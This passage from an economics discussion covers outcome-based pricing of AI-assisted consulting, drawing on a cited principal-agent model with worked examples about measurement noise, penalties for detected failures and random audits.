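The buyer may in turn want its supplier to bear some of the loss. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, use principal-agent theory to ask how far consultants who use AI can be paid by results. (They disclose discussions with three executives at the consulting firm Accenture and a gift from Accenture to Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford, and state that the firm had no control over the paper.) In their model, payment can depend on outcomes, on inputs such as hours, or on both,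 and the best balance is

weight on outcomes / weight on inputs = noise in costs / noise in outcomes

where noise means variance. AI systems that record their own performance make outcomes easier to measure. They don't show whether a client's sales rose because of the AI or because a competitor closed. Suppose errors of measurement contribute 3 to the noise in outcomes, uncertainty about the cause contributes 1, and the noise in costs is 1. The weight on outcomes is then a quarter of the weight on inputs. Perfect measurement would raise it until the two weights are equal, but no further.

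Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that many contracts will permanently combine payment for results with other charges. The form of payment affects which design a supplier prefers. A supplier with a fixed fee keeps what it saves by using the cheap generalist. A supplier that charges for tokens or hours earns more from a long pipeline, whether or not the pipeline prevents failures. Payment by results could correct both incentives, but only for results that someone observes.

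A supplier pays no penalty for an undetected failure. If only a fifth of failures are detected, a contract that charges the supplier the full 100 for each detected failure costs it an average of 20 per failure. That is half of what it would take to make the pipeline worthwhile, so the penalty would have to exceed 200. A supplier may refuse such a contract or be unable to pay, and a higher penalty also gives it more reason to hide failures. Alternatively, if random audits raise the share of failures detected from a fifth to a half, a penalty of 100 is enough, provided that the audits don't cost more than the failures they prevent.
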